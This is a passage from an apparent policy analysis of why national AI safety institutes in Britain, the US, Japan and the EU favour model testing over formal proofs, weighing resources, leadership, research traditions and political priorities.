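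Hiring also differs. CFG describes the British institute as built from scratch in a flexible, startup-like way, and the American and Japanese ones as growing more slowly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with attracting top technical people despite paying less than the private sector. J-AISI reports that limits on civil servants' pay make hiring hard. CAISI accepts only US citizens, and none of its teams was hiring at the end of September 2026. Low pay is a common problem for governments, so it can't explain the differences, but Britain seems to have found ways around it.

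Adan and colleagues show how resources affect the institutes' roles in testing. They coded what all ten members of the international network did in its three published joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks about fraud, but there is no record of it running a model. The EU AI Office ran tests that other institutes had designed. An institute without computing power or access to models can contribute good ideas and still depend on others to test them.

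Proof would change this for some questions, because an institute could check many finished proofs on an ordinary computer without running the model. No small institute favours proofs, despite this advantage. A small institute would still need a specialist who could read the specification and judge whether it was the right one, and such a person is hard to spare.

Two planned expansions could show how much an institute's size matters. Japan's government wants J-AISI to double its staff to about 60. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) proposes raising CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. If both institutes grow and still ignore formal methods, lack of resources was probably not their main reason for doing so.

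### The people in charge

Some of the differences seem to depend on who works at each institute. If this is the main cause, an institute's interest in proof should start when a particular person arrives and fade or change when they leave.

The start of Safeguarded AI closely fits the explanation that research follows the interests of the people who lead it. Dalrymple had a plan for guaranteed safe AI before ARIA gave him a programme, and a different director could have spent the same £59 million on something else. UK AISI's work on debate similarly followed Irving, who had helped invent the method before he joined and took it with him to Resolution.

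A few people have also worked with bodies in more than one country. Yoshua Bengio worked on ARIA's programme, the EU's Code of Practice and both Singapore meetings, and UK AISI lists him on its advisory board. Kathleen Fisher has worked for both DARPA and ARIA. Some documents from different countries may be similar partly because the same few people helped write them.

The American institute hired Paul Christiano, who had co-written the original debate proposal with Irving and founded an organisation for theoretical alignment research. Britain and the US had each hired someone who had helped devise debate, but only Britain built a research programme around it. Individuals had more influence where they also had money and time. The American institute had about $10 million a year and has changed its name twice since Christiano joined.

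Influential people don't always get their way, either. The second Singapore Consensus gave formal verification much less space than the first, even though Bengio and other supporters of verification were still on the steering committee. Support for formal methods can also continue after a programme's leadership changes. DARPA has funded them under several managers, and ARIA kept them at the centre of Safeguarded AI after Ammann replaced Dalrymple, though she had helped run the programme from the beginning.

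UK AISI is now the best place to test this explanation. It has lost Irving and at least two members of the alignment team, but the government has promised it another £120 million. If the institute stops funding theory despite having more money, that would be strong evidence that the people mattered more than the budget.

### Research traditions

A country with many formal methods researchers has more people to hire and more officials who have heard of the subject, so we might expect its safety institute to take more interest in proof.

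Japan is the hardest case for the idea that expertise spreads naturally from a country's researchers to its institute. Three of J-AISI's partners, IPA, AIST and NII, have long experience with formal methods, and IPA houses the institute. Yet J-AISI has published testing guides that don't mention formal methods.

Much of the Japanese tradition concerns precise specifications for ordinary software and rules for cars. That would explain why J-AISI doesn't try to verify chatbots, but not why it asks companies to review an AI agent's permissions with a checklist when its partners know how to check them exhaustively.

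J-AISI reports joint research with Kyoto University, which has experts on formal methods, but it describes this work as a study of how laws, standards and certification could apply to new technologies. The institute went to researchers for help with its existing job, which it has defined as evaluation and standards.

France and the US also count against the idea. France's institute includes Inria, which has extensive expertise in proof, but the institute advised the international network to begin with quick tests. The US institute, CAISI, is part of NIST, which recommended formal methods to the White House in 2016. Singapore slightly supports the idea, since its institute is at Luke Ong's university and has listed mathematical proofs as a research topic.

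Tradition probably matters more for research funders than for the institutes. JST couldn't have funded Hasuo's project without him, and ARIA's theorists were mostly already working on category theory or verification. But all the countries covered in detail here have strong researchers in formal methods, so their traditions can't explain why their institutes differ. A fair test would also need institutes in countries with little expertise in formal methods.

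### Security, competitiveness and standards

Governments have changed what they want from their institutes, and have often renamed them to match. If politics determines method, an institute should rely more or less on tests or proofs after its government's priorities change.

Britain's institute moved towards security. When it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime. A written statement from the same day, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), linked the change to the government's national security plans. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) described the institute's remit as more focused.

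UK AISI's new focus on security didn't stop it from funding theory, at least at first. The institute published its agenda for asymptotic guarantees in May 2025, three months after its change of name, and opened the Alignment Project in July.

In the US, the emphasis moved to competition with China and the worldwide adoption of American AI. NIST cites both technological dominance and adoption as aims in its request for more CAISI funding. These goals favour tests, because a government can rank American and Chinese models only by giving them the same tasks. However, the American institute had already put testing at the centre of its plans under President Biden. The change of government altered what the institute tested and how it described the purpose, but not its basic method.

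More recent American changes have mostly concerned who controls the tests and who sees the results. In June, US senator Budd (2026) objected to reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. His letter describes an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the country's cybersecurity agency to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when AI developers and researchers may see the assessments. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House.

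Even the centre's latest name has little to do with its methods. President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", and Dinner (2026) reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that NASA was rewriting its communications and digital systems too.

Britain, the US, Japan and the EU have given their institutes rather different priorities. Japan, for example, wants companies to use more AI, while the EU wants them to obey a law. All four institutes nevertheless rely on tests, so politics seems to influence which risks they test for, and on whose behalf, more than which method they use.

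The same priority can even lead to opposite choices. UK AISI and ARIA belong to the same government and are both worried about cyberattacks, but they have different jobs. UK AISI's job is to warn about the threat, so it measures how well models can hack. ARIA is meant to invent something new, so it is spending £20 million on software that attackers can't break into.

Standards are the political priority most likely to bring formal methods into an institute's work. CAISI, J-AISI and the EU AI Office all help develop standards or depend on them, and an international standard for using formal methods on neural networks already exists. But NIST describes the American aim as ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards, and a standard for tests could serve that aim as well as a standard for proofs.

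### Seven explanations and very few cases

With so few institutes, some explanation is likely to fit by luck. Suppose one institute out of four stands out, as UK AISI does for its funding of theory, and a false explanation is equally likely to predict any of the four. It has a 1 in 4 chance of being right. Among seven independent false explanations, the chance that at least one is right about which institute stands out is 1 − 0.75⁷, or about 87%.

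The real explanations also overlap. UK AISI had the largest staff and budget, unusually flexible hiring, a founding document that encouraged neglected research, and a chief scientist who had helped to invent debate. Because all of these set it apart from the other three institutes, comparing the four can't show which factor mattered most, or whether UK AISI needed them all. Comparisons over time are more useful, because a budget, a chief scientist or a name can change while the rest stays much the same.

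The institutes also did not choose their methods independently. Araujo and colleagues found that the process leading to Britain's 2023 AI safety summit heavily influenced the British, American and Japanese institutes. If the US and Japan partly copied Britain's emphasis on evaluations, the three institutes are closer to one case than three as evidence that governments prefer tests. The EU AI Office is more independent, since CFG traces the office's regulatory agenda to a time before generative AI became widely known. It also relies on tests, which makes it somewhat less likely that copying is the whole explanation.
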